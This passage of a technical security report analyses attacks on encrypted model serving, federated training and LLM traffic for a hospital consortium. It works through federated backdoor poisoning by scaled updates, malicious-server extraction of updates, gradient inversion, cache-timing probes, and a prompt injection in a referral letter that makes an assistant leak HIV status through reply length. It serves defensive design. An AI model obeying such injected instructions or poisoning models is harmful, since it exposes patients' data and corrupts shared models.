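A company that serves a model in plaintext could easily spot extraction, because the slope method submits pairs of nearly identical inputs, many of which look nothing like a scan. The cloud server cannot see these patterns because the queries are encrypted. Encryption also hides altered shares from it.

The server can still count queries, but a high count could come from either an attempt to steal the model or a busy radiology department. At 300 queries a day, one hospital would need 27 years to submit the 3 million that Carlini and colleagues used, while twelve hospitals working together would need a little over two years.

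A hospital can inspect scans before encrypting them, which would expose an employee who submits strange images but wouldn't help if the hospital itself were stealing the model. Scanners could also sign their images, and the client could then prove in zero knowledge that each encrypted input carries a valid signature, though this would take considerable computation. The server can also add noise to the encrypted scores. An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating queries and averaging the results, but halving it takes four times as many queries. The noise would also make diagnoses less precise for honest users.

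### Whether the hospitals should pay for secrecy

In the hospital example, the vendor has few secrets left to protect. An intruder at the cloud company could copy the plaintext model without querying it. The hospitals already have the last joint version and lack only the vendor's tuning. The joint version is probably close enough to the tuned model for developing evasion attacks.

A hospital could probably imitate that tuning without any of these attacks. At 300 scans a day, it receives about 110,000 sets of scores a year and could train its own copy to reproduce them. Every query would be a real patient's scan, so neither query inspection nor a protocol like SIMC would detect anything wrong.

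The hospitals should therefore keep the CKKS design, set a daily quota for each hospital, and rely on a contract that forbids training on the scores. Their threat model should record that a determined participant could learn the tuning. If overflow forces them to adopt a hybrid protocol, they should choose one that resists malicious clients, because the extra overhead now looks modest and a protocol without that protection could reveal the last layer in a few months. A vendor that sells the same model to hundreds of unknown clients has more to lose and might reasonably accept even Muse's original overhead.

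## Joint training with encrypted updates

The twelve hospitals have to train a classifier together before the vendor can tune and sign it. They use federated learning, in which each hospital keeps its scans and shares only the results of training. In each round, the coordinating server sends every hospital the current model. Each hospital trains it on a batch of its own scans and returns an update. The update is either a gradient, which lists how far and in which direction each parameter should move, or the complete set of retrained parameters. The server averages the updates and starts the next round.

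Updates can reveal the data used to compute them, especially to someone who sees many from the same participant. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) cites a membership inference attack that combined one participant's updates over many rounds and identified 25.3% of the training records, while wrongly flagging one in a thousand non-members. With a single snapshot, it identified 0.18%. The hospitals use secure aggregation for this reason.

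### Masks that cancel

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, have updates of 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. Each pair agrees on a random mask: 30 for A and B, 55 for A and C, and 18 for B and C. One member of each pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +30 +55 | 89 |
| B | 7 | −30 +18 | 96 |
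| C | 2 | −55 −18 | 30 |

The server adds 89, 96 and 30 to get 215, which is 13 modulo 101. This is the sum of the three updates, but the server can't learn anything about them from any one of the numbers it received.

If B loses its connection, the masks no longer cancel. The server gets 89 + 30, which is 18 modulo 101, although A and C's updates add up to 6. In the original protocol, designed at Google, participants give one another shares of their mask secrets in advance, so the remaining hospitals can help the server remove B's masks.

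A dishonest server could exploit this by claiming that B had dropped out, obtaining B's masks and unmasking the 96 it had already received. Each hospital therefore adds a second, individual mask. According to *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022), the other participants release the pairwise masks of a participant that has left, or the individual mask of one that remains. They first sign the list of remaining participants, which stops the server from giving different hospitals different lists.

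Masks cannot hide what can be worked out from the sum. A and B could pool their updates and subtract them from 13 to get C's. With twelve hospitals, eleven would have to pool their updates to get the twelfth's.

### A server that sends different models

The security proofs for secure aggregation take each honest participant's input as given, but in federated learning that input is an update that depends on the model the server sends. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows how a malicious server can use this dependence to extract one participant's update from the sum, even if the aggregation protocol is perfect. The server needs no help from any participant, and the proofs for the two leading protocols also assume a malicious server.

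The attack relies on ReLU outputting 0 for any input that isn't positive. If a neuron has weights of 0 and a bias of −1, it outputs 0 for every scan. Slightly changing its parameters doesn't change that output, so its gradient is zero. In a plain ReLU network, the server can set the first layer's weights to zero and make every bias zero or negative. Training then produces a zero gradient for everything except the last layer's bias, which is too small a part of the update to matter.

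The server sends the real model to A and the dead one to B and C. A sends 89 as before. B's and C's updates are now 0, so B sends −30 + 18, which is 89 modulo 101, and C sends −55 − 18, which is 28. The total is 206, or 4 modulo 101. The masks have cancelled as they should, so this total is A's update.

The server could expose all twelve hospitals in twelve attack rounds, with honest rounds in between. If the hospitals return retrained parameters instead of gradients, eleven will return the dead model unchanged, and the server subtracts eleven copies of it from the sum. *Flamingo* (2023) describes a variant in which the server chooses models for two participants so that their updates cancel, leaving the third's update in the sum.

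### From a gradient back to a scan

When an update is computed from a single scan, the server can sometimes recover the pixels by dividing the gradients for the weights by the gradient for the bias. Suppose the scan has two pixels, with values 0.8 and 0.3, and a neuron in the first layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. If the error changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in the neuron's output, the gradient is 0.5·0.8 = 0.40 for w₁, 0.5·0.3 = 0.15 for w₂, and 0.5 for b. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives the pixel values, 0.8 and 0.3.

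With a batch of scans, the same division gives only a weighted average of their pixels, so the attacker has to search for the individual scans. It starts with made-up images, computes the gradient they would produce in the same model, and adjusts them until this gradient is close to the one it recovered. A penalty for implausible images helps the search. Large batches and several training steps per round make reconstruction harder, but *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes malicious servers that alter the model to overcome both protections.

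Pasquini and colleagues also built a less conspicuous attack that reveals only whether a hospital trained on a particular scan. The server modifies the target hospital's model so that two chosen parameters receive a non-zero gradient only if that scan is in the batch. It sends the other hospitals a model in which those two parameters never receive a gradient. Training is otherwise normal.

On three collections of small photographs, this "canary gradient" detected every image that was present, and its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images. The errors were false alarms, usually caused by similar-looking images. The server would need a copy of the patient's scan to use this method on the hospitals. The server could then learn that a specialist cancer centre had trained on that scan, which may reveal the diagnosis.

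### Checking that everyone has the same model

A hospital can easily notice that its whole gradient is zero and refuse to send it. If the eleven hospitals with dead models refuse, only the target's masked update arrives, and the server cannot unmask it. The canary attack leaves only two suspicious zeros, which would not stand out because honest gradients contain many.

The hospitals can check more reliably by comparing hashes of the model each one received. Participants in federated learning usually communicate only through the server, which could replace the hashes, so each hospital has to sign its hash. Twelve hospitals that know one another could also use a separate channel with almost no effort.

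*Flamingo* builds the comparison into the masks. Each member of a pair adds the hash of the model it received to the seed from which it generates that round's mask. If A and B have different models, A might add 30 while B subtracts 71, so the masks do not cancel and the sum is useless to the server. The method requires no extra messages. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) instead has several intermediate servers pass on an authentication code for the model, and a participant that receives conflicting codes stops training. This works only if the intermediate servers do not all collude.

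None of these checks stops a server that sends the same malicious model to everyone. Such a server may recover data from the sum, though it usually cannot tell which hospital the data came from. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes revealing an element of the sum only if a minimum number of honest participants contributed to it. Its guarantee covers a malicious server that colludes with some participants.

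However, this scheme reveals where each participant's update is non-zero. A canary gradient indicates whether a participant had the scan by being zero or non-zero, so the server could probably identify which hospital had it, even if every hospital received the same model. The scheme's stated aim is to prevent reconstruction, not membership inference.

A simpler option is for the hospitals to agree on the first model among themselves, compute each later model from the announced sum, and compare hashes of the result. The server then never chooses a model. But each hospital still influences the next model through its own update. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a malicious participant can use this influence to reconstruct other participants' data.

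### A poisoned update in the sum

A participant may also want to corrupt the model. Suppose one parameter is 0.50, eleven honest hospitals each send an update of +0.01, and the twelfth wants the parameter to be 0.80. The server averages the twelve updates, so the twelfth hospital multiplies the change it wants by 12 and sends 12·0.30 = 3.6. The new value is 0.50 + (3.6 + 0.11)/12, or about 0.81. In general, an attacker among n participants who wants to replace model G with model X sends n(X − G). The honest updates change the result only slightly if training has nearly converged.

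In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2020), the attacker trained an image classifier to label cars with an unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds, then scaled up the update in this way. After the attacker took part in a single round, the joint model reached 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. A hospital could do the same, using a mark on a scan as the unusual feature.

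Secure aggregation hides the oversized update but not its effect on the sum. In the example, the sum is 3.71 when it would normally be about 0.12. The server could discard any round whose sum exceeds a threshold, but it wouldn't know which hospital to exclude, so the attacker could sabotage training by repeating the attack. A patient attacker could stay below the threshold by making smaller changes over many rounds.

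### Limiting what one participant can do

In a norm-bound proof, each hospital commits to its update and proves in zero knowledge that the update is no larger than an agreed limit and that the masked number it sent contains the same update. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023) adds such proofs to secure aggregation. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) has participants verify shares of one another's updates, supports checks other than size, and removes updates that fail. In its test with 100 participants, a tenth of them malicious, a round of training a digit classifier took 2.4 seconds.

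*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reports that its checks increase communication by only about a tenth. A participant needs up to 80 seconds of computation for 250,000 parameters. If that time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a network the size of ResNet-18, with 11.7 million parameters, would take about an hour per round. Hospitals that train overnight could probably accept this.

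A norm bound slows poisoning but does not prevent it. If the limit in the example is 0.02, twice an honest update, the attacker can move the parameter by at most 0.02/12 per round. Moving it by 0.30 would then take about 180 rounds, or about 60 with three colluding hospitals, assuming that the honest updates have no net effect on the parameter. The hospitals should also limit the overall length of each update, because a limit of 0.01 on each of a million parameters still allows a length of 10.

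Backdoors for rare inputs are especially hard to stop because few honest scans counteract them. Lycklama and colleagues point out that a useful model has to learn rare examples as well as common ones. If the hospitals lowered the limit enough to block every backdoor, the model would probably learn little from a hospital with unusual patients.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that extreme values cannot dominate. The median of the twelve updates in the example is 0.01, whatever the attacker sends. The median is hard to compute on encrypted data because the server cannot see which number is larger. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) says it is unclear whether such rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation, which mostly computes sums. The paper cites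 recent work that evaluates robust rules under homomorphic encryption instead.

In a test in *HE-OFT* with five participants, 1,000 encrypted comparisons, packed into 81 sequential steps, took 17.5 minutes, or about 13 seconds a step. Each ciphertext held 16,384 numbers. Sorting twelve numbers without decrypting them takes 39 comparisons, so finding the median for each of a million parameters would take nearly nine hours per round on similar hardware. A median also tends to ignore a hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's. Yue and colleagues found that defences meant to improve robustness may also increase the leakage of other participants' data.

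An attested aggregation server avoids the encrypted comparisons. Each hospital sends its update to a program inside a trusted execution environment, which reads the updates, applies the median or any other check, and releases only the result. Subtle poisoning can still pass these checks. The hospitals can also use attestation to confirm that the program sends everyone the same model. This approach takes little computing time, but the updates are in plaintext inside the machine, so their secrecy depends on the hardware and its maker.

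For twelve identifiable institutions, the best choice is probably to combine norm-bound proofs with a test of each new model on scans that no participant supplied for training. The test may reveal a general loss of accuracy, but it will miss a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the test scans.

### Splitting the decryption key

The hospitals could replace the masks with homomorphic encryption, for instance to compute a median or to keep the finished model secret from one another. If they all held the same decryption key, a single hospital colluding with the server would expose every update. Threshold encryption avoids this by splitting the key so that only a sufficiently large group can decrypt.

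The earlier CKKS example used the ciphertext (37, 5), the key 5 and arithmetic modulo 101. Three hospitals could split that key into shares of 2, 1 and 2. To decrypt, each hospital multiplies 37 by its share, which gives 74, 37 and 74. These add up to 185, or 84 modulo 101. Subtracting 84 from the ciphertext's second number, 5, gives 22 modulo 101, the same result as before. But 37 is public, so anyone who sees the first hospital's 74 can divide it by 37 to find that hospital's key share, 2.

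Each hospital therefore adds random noise, called smudging noise, to its result before sending it. The noise must also hide the error inside the ciphertext, for the same reason as with released CKKS scores.

The standard recommendation is smudging noise 2^64 times as wide as the ciphertext's error. The numbers must then be large enough to hold both the message and the noise, which can easily double the data sent. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2026; first presented in 2024) finds that when participants only want an average, CKKS still performs about as well as BFV, an exact scheme that needs the same protection.

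In *Pushing Forward*, the same researchers remove the need for such wide noise. Each participant encrypts its update with its own key and stores the error it used. When each participant helps decrypt the sum, it subtracts that error and adds a little fresh noise, so the final result no longer contains the original errors.

This alone would be unsafe, because the server could add a hospital's ciphertext to its decryption share and recover the update with only the fresh noise added. The participants therefore also include random key shares that sum to zero across the group. Like the pairwise masks, these shares hide each update and cancel out in the sum. The method works only for averages and other weighted sums. Participants must never reuse the public random part of a ciphertext in another round.

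### Averaging away the noise

*HE-OFT* is designed to let organisations use a joint model without anyone possessing it. Each participant trains the final layer of a public network once and uploads the encrypted changes. To classify a record, a participant sends encrypted features to the server, which applies the encrypted layer. A quorum then re-encrypts the predicted label so that only the participant who asked can read it. The system reached 61 to 79% accuracy on five tasks, compared with 20 to 48% for participants training alone.

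This design prevents the attacks in which a server chooses the model, but the shared decryption has its own weakness, which Kanpak and colleagues describe as follows.

1. A participant working with the server submits the same query many times. The computation has no randomness, so the server produces the same ciphertext (c₀, c₁) each time.
2. Each answer contains the same value, c₀ + c₁s, plus new smudging noise. The attacker averages the answers, and the noise shrinks with the square root of their number.
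3. Once the remaining noise is less than half a unit in each of the 2^15 coefficients, rounding removes it completely.
4. The attacker subtracts c₀ and solves for the secret key s.

If the noise has standard deviation σ, this takes about 81σ² repetitions, because the average is reliable only when its standard deviation falls to about a ninth of a unit. Their software uses noise eight times as wide as a fresh encryption's. With a quorum of ten, they estimate about 5 × 10^5 repetitions.

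That estimate seems too high for the strongest attacker in their model. Fresh encryption noise commonly has a standard deviation of 3.2, so each member's noise would have a standard deviation of 25.6. Averaging away the noise of all ten members would take 81·10·25.6², or about 530,000, repetitions, which matches their figure. But their attacker may control nine of the ten members and would know the noise those nine added. The attacker would then need to average away only the honest member's noise, which would take about 53,000 repetitions. At 56 seconds per query, the fastest time they project with a graphics processor, the attack would take about five weeks instead of eleven months.

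Kanpak and colleagues say the system must check for duplicate queries. They also recommend widening the noise to 2^25, which makes the number of repetitions needed impractically large without affecting the label. This noise is still much narrower than the standard rule requires. They cannot follow the rule with their current settings without destroying the answer, so their privacy proof does not cover the system they measured.

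The attackers covered by these analyses differ in ways that matter for the assumption list.

| Analysis | Who the attacker controls | Whether they may break the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging with individual keys, in *Pushing Forward* | The server and all but one participant | No |
| *HE-OFT*, main privacy proof | The server and one participant fewer than a quorum | No |
| *HE-OFT*, repeated queries | The same | No; resubmitting a query is allowed |
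| *HE-OFT*, proof for cheating participants | One participant fewer than a quorum; the server is honest | Yes, if they also prove that their messages are well formed |

*HE-OFT* does not include the proofs required in the last row. It also does not claim that the model stays correct when participants cheat. A hospital that uploads an oversized change could therefore poison the encrypted layer, and nobody could inspect it afterwards.

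No row covers a server that cheats. Such a server could ask the quorum to decrypt part of the secret model instead of a predicted label. The honest members could not tell the two ciphertexts apart without breaking the encryption. For a task with four labels, the entire shared layer fits in one ciphertext, so one such request could reveal it. To prevent this, somebody must recompute every answer and compare the ciphertexts bit for bit, or the server must prove that it ran the agreed computation.

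Key generation needs protection too. Each participant publishes a share of the public key, and the sum of the shares is the full key. A participant who publishes last can submit a public key of its own minus everyone else's shares, so that the sum is a key for which it alone holds the secret. It can then read every upload. To prevent this, all participants commit to their shares before revealing them, which takes one extra round of messages.

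The hospitals have little reason to accept these risks, because they don't need to keep the classifier secret from one another and they only need a sum. They should keep the pairwise masks, include the model's hash in the mask seeds, and consider threshold encryption only if they later need a model that none of them is allowed to hold.

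## What encrypted traffic and response times reveal about prompts

When a doctor asks the hospitals' assistant about a patient, the answer arrives a word or two at a time. TLS leaves the size and timing of each message visible on the network, and researchers have used these to identify the topic of a conversation and sometimes to reconstruct its text.

### Why a streamed reply exposes its words

With the ciphers in common use, a TLS ciphertext is as long as its plaintext plus a constant. This matters for language models because they write one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Many services send each token in its own encrypted message as soon as the model produces it, so that users don't have to wait for the whole answer.

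Suppose the assistant repeats a patient's complaint, "I have an itchy rash." Every message also carries some fixed text around the token. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, measured 102 bytes of it in the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. With the same overhead, the sentence would produce this row of sizes:

| Token | I | have | an | itchy | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
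| Characters, including the space before | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Message size in bytes | 103 | 107 | 105 | 108 | 107 | 103 |

An observer subtracts 102 from each size and gets the lengths 1, 5, 3, 6, 5, 1. "I need an extra dose." has the same lengths, so the observer can't tell from the lengths alone what the assistant wrote.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to translate sequences of token lengths into sentences. By their count of English nouns, "She has a ____ and a ____", with four and five letters missing, has about 800,000 possible completions. To narrow the options, they gave the model each reconstructed sentence as context for the next and trained it on sample replies from the target assistant, which tends to repeat stock phrases. The method accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and identified the topic of 55%.

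Cloudflare, which hosts models for other companies, responded by adding text of random length to each token. Several providers now also put more than one token in a message, which only partly hides the token lengths. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a single token from DeepSeek's API takes up roughly 266 bytes, so a message of 804 bytes probably holds three tokens. Subtracting 264 bytes of overhead for each token leaves 12 characters of text.

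### Recognising one topic

An attacker can learn what a conversation is about without reading the words. Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested this on 28 models from the main commercial providers in *Whisper Leak* (2025).

1. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, sending each once.
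2. They inserted extra spaces at random so that stored results from earlier questions would not affect the timing.
3. They recorded the size of each encrypted message in the reply and the time since the previous one.
4. They trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering conversations, and tested them on 20 versions of the question that the classifiers had not seen.

They scored the attack by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and they put random guessing at 50%.

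The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models in the paper's table, although its text gives 17. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, the classifier scored 100.0% using sizes alone and 64.3% using timing alone. Sending tokens in large batches gave only partial protection. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens per message, and the attack still scored 83.5%.

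### False alarms at 10,000 to 1

These scores come from a test in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. An internet provider monitoring the public would find a far smaller share. If there are 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces ten false alarms for each conversation about it. If the classifier also misses some of those conversations, there are more than ten false alarms per correct detection.

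| Share of target conversations caught | False alarms per hit at a rate of 0.1% | False alarms per hit at a rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1 |
| 20% | 50 | 5 |
| 5% | 200 | 20 |

If one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic, a classifier that catches a fifth of those conversations and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will produce about 98% false alerts.

McDonald and Bar Or project much better results at this ratio, with 100% precision for 17 models while catching 20% of the targets. The projection relies on a fairly small test that produced no false alarms. When n harmless conversations produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Even if the test had included all 11,716 background questions, the rate could be as high as 0.026%, or about 13 false alarms for each target caught.

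The test sets were probably smaller than the full collection. For four models, the classifier's precision drops to exactly 10.5% when it has to catch half of its targets. A single false alarm among about 2,340 questions, a fifth of the collection, would produce that figure. With a test set of that size, "100% precision" could still mean as many as 64 false alarms per hit. Microsoft also warns, in its account of the research, that the volume and diversity of the data limit these estimates.

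A hospital is a much easier target than the general public. Suppose one in 50 conversations with the assistant concerns HIV. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 20%, about 80% of alarms would be correct. Classification would be harder because the other conversations are also medical, but an observer can combine several conversations about one patient. The team should therefore estimate the share of correct alarms for its own traffic before dismissing the attack.

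### Which providers changed their services

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and collected all their results before the providers made changes. OpenAI and xAI changed their services in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some of the others declined, and several never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each message in a field called "obfuscation". Mistral calls its equivalent field "p".

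Microsoft says its change reduces the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. In the researchers' test on GPT-4o mini, hosted by Microsoft, the score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. The claim and the result are compatible because a high score can still come with many false alarms. In the main experiment, a score of 93.4% corresponded to a projected precision of 2.3% when the classifier caught a tenth of its targets, or more than 40 false alarms per hit. That many false alarms would burden an internet provider looking for one conversation in 10,000, but the same score could be enough in the hospital.

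An application can also undo its provider's defence. Many companies build chatbots that call a large provider's model and relay its answers through their own website. Zhang and colleagues found that common website software splits the provider's batches and sends the user one token at a time, without the padding. Their classifier, trained to choose among ten medical topics, was right 73% of the time on traffic from GPT-4o's programming interface and 92% on traffic from a chatbot that relayed GPT's answers. Only the chatbots run by the largest vendors had full protection, out of seven kinds of deployment examined. The hospitals therefore have to pad the connection to the doctor's screen, whether or not the model's supplier pads its own traffic.

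### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a small, fast model or another shortcut guess several tokens ahead. The large model checks all the guesses in one pass, keeps them up to the first mistake, and continues from there. Correct guesses are sent together, so the user receives larger messages when the text is more predictable. Padding each token to the same length doesn't hide this pattern, because a message's size still depends on how many tokens it contains.

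Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, recorded the replies to 50 medical questions and trained a classifier to recognise which question a user had asked. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The temperature in the table sets how random the model's replies are.

| Scheme | Source of the guesses | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
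|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of existing text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences the model produced earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's internal values | 77.6% | 24.0% |

The EAGLE figures come from a server more than 1,500 miles from the user. With that server, a classifier that used only message timing reached 14.4%, which fell to 6.4% when Wei and colleagues simulated a busy server. Their own attack uses packet sizes, which do not change with load, so it was unaffected.

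Questions that all began "What are the symptoms of" were about as easy to tell apart as varied ones, which suggests that a shared medical style would not protect the hospitals. When users rephrased the questions, the accuracy of identifying them fell to between 18.8% and 40%. These lower figures apply to doctors who type freely, while the higher ones apply to an assistant with a menu of standard questions.

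### Shared caches

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. Many services store the intermediate results in a cache and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) explains that the server then only has to load stored values from memory for the repeated part, so the first token of the reply arrives sooner. If different users share the cache, one user can infer from a fast reply that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

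Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers timed 250 replies to these matching prompts and compared them with 250 replies to fresh prompts. They found caching at eight providers, and caches shared between unrelated customers at seven. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into numbers for searching. Its chat model, GPT-4o mini, shared a cache only within each organisation. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues notified them.

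Separating caches by organisation does not isolate users who reach a provider through a shared account. OpenRouter is a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, by default under its own credentials. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested three providers in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that contacted them directly. However, one user's prompts produced cache hits for another when both went through OpenRouter's default mode.

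- At Groq, the replies stated how many tokens came from the cache, so an attacker did not need to time anything. They reported a hit in every test between accounts.
- At Fireworks, the first token arrived after 386 milliseconds on average instead of 428, a difference far too consistent to be chance.
- At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests hit the cache. Fahey counts this as sharing, although it is well below the 50% he had set as his threshold.

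The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider keys. Fahey concludes that the providers treated each set of credentials as a trust boundary, while OpenRouter used the same credentials for unrelated users. The twelve hospitals would make the same mistake if their assistant kept one cache for all of them. A user at one hospital could then test whether another had sent a particular referral letter.

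### Turning observation into questions

An attacker who can send inputs as well as observe traffic can choose what to measure, much as Bleichenbacher chose his ciphertexts, instead of relying on whatever the doctor types.

In cache probing, the attacker guesses the start of a prompt, such as a patient's name and date of birth, and times the reply. A fast reply suggests a cache hit, which confirms the guess, and the attacker can then guess the next words. However, each probe also enters the shared cache, so the attacker learns nothing by repeating it until the entry expires. A single timing is often inconclusive. Gu and colleagues report average precision of 0.71 to 0.90 for timings taken on the user's side, in tests that used prefixes of thousands of tokens. Where users share a cache, an attacker could therefore realistically confirm that someone sent a known document, but reading an unknown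 one word by word would be considerably harder.

Carlini and Nasr (2024) compare passive and active attacks in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*. By only observing traffic, they identified the topic of conversations on open-source systems with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish specific messages or infer the user's language.

Carlini and Nasr's active attacker controls part of the prompt but sees only how long the reply takes. In their example, a company's research tool wraps a user's private text in a template and sends it from the user's device to another company's model. The tool's maker can change the template, send many versions, and time the replies. With this kind of access, Carlini and Nasr recovered phone numbers and credit card numbers from prompts on open-source systems. They describe the assumptions as strong, but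 liken their attacker to the chosen-plaintext attacker that cryptographers routinely assume.

The outside clinic has similar access, because its referral letters become part of the assistant's prompt. A letter could contain an instruction to give a long answer if the patient's record mentions HIV and a short one otherwise. If the assistant obeys this prompt injection, anyone recording the traffic can tell from the number of messages whether the record mentions HIV, even if the messages are all the same size. The clinic would only need an accomplice on the network to record the traffic.

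The side channel can expose other people's data too. REST takes its guesses from a store of existing text, so any tokens that arrive together must be in that store. Wei and colleagues asked a model to continue phrases they had already extracted, and noted which tokens arrived together. In three hours they collected about 200,000 distinct sequences, compared with 70,000 when they asked for random paragraphs. If the hospitals filled such a store with past conversations, any doctor with a login could extract pieces of those conversations.

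Zhang and colleagues use probes to improve their guesses about a conversation they have already recorded.

1. The attacker sends many prompts to the same service and records the traffic of each, which gives a collection of known conversations.
2. A classifier guesses the topic of the victim's conversation, and the attacker retrieves known conversations on that topic with similar traffic.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the recorded lengths, and a second model guesses the prompt.
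4. The attacker sends the guessed prompt to the service. If its traffic is closer to the victim's than the earlier examples were, it joins the collection, and the attacker repeats the search.

The attack reportedly recovers about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. Every medical prompt was a question about which disease on a list best matched a set of symptoms, so free conversation would probably be harder to recover. Even so, the attacker can probe at leisure, weeks after recording the conversation, and the probes leave no trace on the victim's connection.

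### What the defences achieve

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, show why hiding one traffic feature isn't enough. They recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models on their own server and trained a classifier to identify the model. The classifier was right 95.7% of the time with all the traffic measurements and 95.8% without the packet-size measurements, because statistics about bursts (runs of messages in one direction) contain much the same information.

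They also recorded groups of software agents working together on ten kinds of task. Without any size measurements, the classifier still identified the task 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. This was a laboratory test in which the observer knew the possible answers in advance and where each conversation began and ended. The results still suggest that an assistant that calls other tools can be recognised by the timing of its messages as well as their sizes.

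The published tests of defences use different attacks, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Attack score before and after | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text in each message | 97.5% to 92.9% AUPRC | Extra bytes in each message | McDonald and Bar Or |
| Up to 48 random bytes per message | 100% to 27% accuracy (REST) | Roughly 5 to 8 times the text | Wei and colleagues |
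| Every message padded to 1,024 bytes | Down to guessing, 2% accuracy | 230 times the text | Wei and colleagues |
| Five tokens per message | 98.2% to 94.8% AUPRC | Text appears in small jumps | McDonald and Bar Or |
| Tokens from 20 passes of the model per message | 65% to 9.2% (LADE); 100% to 52% (REST) | 20 times as long between updates | Wei and colleagues |
| Dummy messages at random times | 98.1% to 93.3% AUPRC | 2 to 3 times the traffic, no delay | McDonald and Bar Or |
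| A separate cache for each account | Sharing found, then none found | No savings on text that others have sent | Fahey |

McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for their rows because it resisted the defences. For most of the other models they tested, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk. They simulated the batches and dummy messages on recorded traffic rather than testing them on a running service.

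With DeepSeek's overhead of 264 bytes, fixed padding would increase a message from about 268 bytes to 1,288, which is less than five times. The figure of 230 times counts only the text of the tokens, which averages four or five characters per message. A padded reply of 500 tokens would take about 0.64 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph, so bandwidth is a weak reason for a hospital to refuse padding. A more serious objection is that padding leaves the timing and number of messages visible.

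Random delays are a poor defence for caches because, as *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) points out, an attacker needs only a reliable statistical difference between hits and misses. The paper proposes keeping private entries separate and sharing the rest, which preserves more of the speed than giving each user a cache. That could be worthwhile for a provider with millions of customers. A group of twelve hospitals can give each hospital its own cache, though each will then have to process the assistant's standard instructions separately.

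### A fixed schedule for the assistant

The hospitals can hide the size, timing and number of messages by sending replies on a fixed schedule. As soon as a question arrives, the assistant starts sending one 1,024-byte message every tenth of a second, containing whatever tokens are ready, or filler if there are none. In Pouryousef and colleagues' recordings, messages typically arrived 19 to 52 milliseconds apart, so each scheduled message would hold about two to five tokens and the doctor would hardly notice the delay. After the reply ends, the assistant keeps sending filler until the total time reaches a multiple of ten seconds. An observer learns only which ten-second band the reply fell into, and each band uses about 100 kilobytes of traffic.

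The clinic's malicious letter could still move a reply from one band to another. If that risk is unacceptable, every reply has to take the same time, and doctors have to ask again to get the rest of a longer answer. The questions need padding too, because Pouryousef and colleagues could sort prompts into six kinds with 52% accuracy from the request alone, largely because of its length.

The schedule also protects the hospitals' CKKS keys. An assistant that receives the hospital's hidden marker for "no result" has little to explain, so its reply will be short. The cloud company can see the reply's length and could use it for the reaction attack. The software inside the confidential machine must therefore pad the traffic before it reaches the company's network.

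The assumption list has to state that the hospital would not notice an observer, because listening leaves no trace. The team can instead test the schedule in advance. McDonald and Bar Or have published their code, so the hospitals can record their own padded traffic, including "no result" replies, and train the same classifiers on it. They should collect several thousand harmless conversations, because even 3,000 without a false alarm would only show that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.1%.

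## Confidential hardware and what attestation proves

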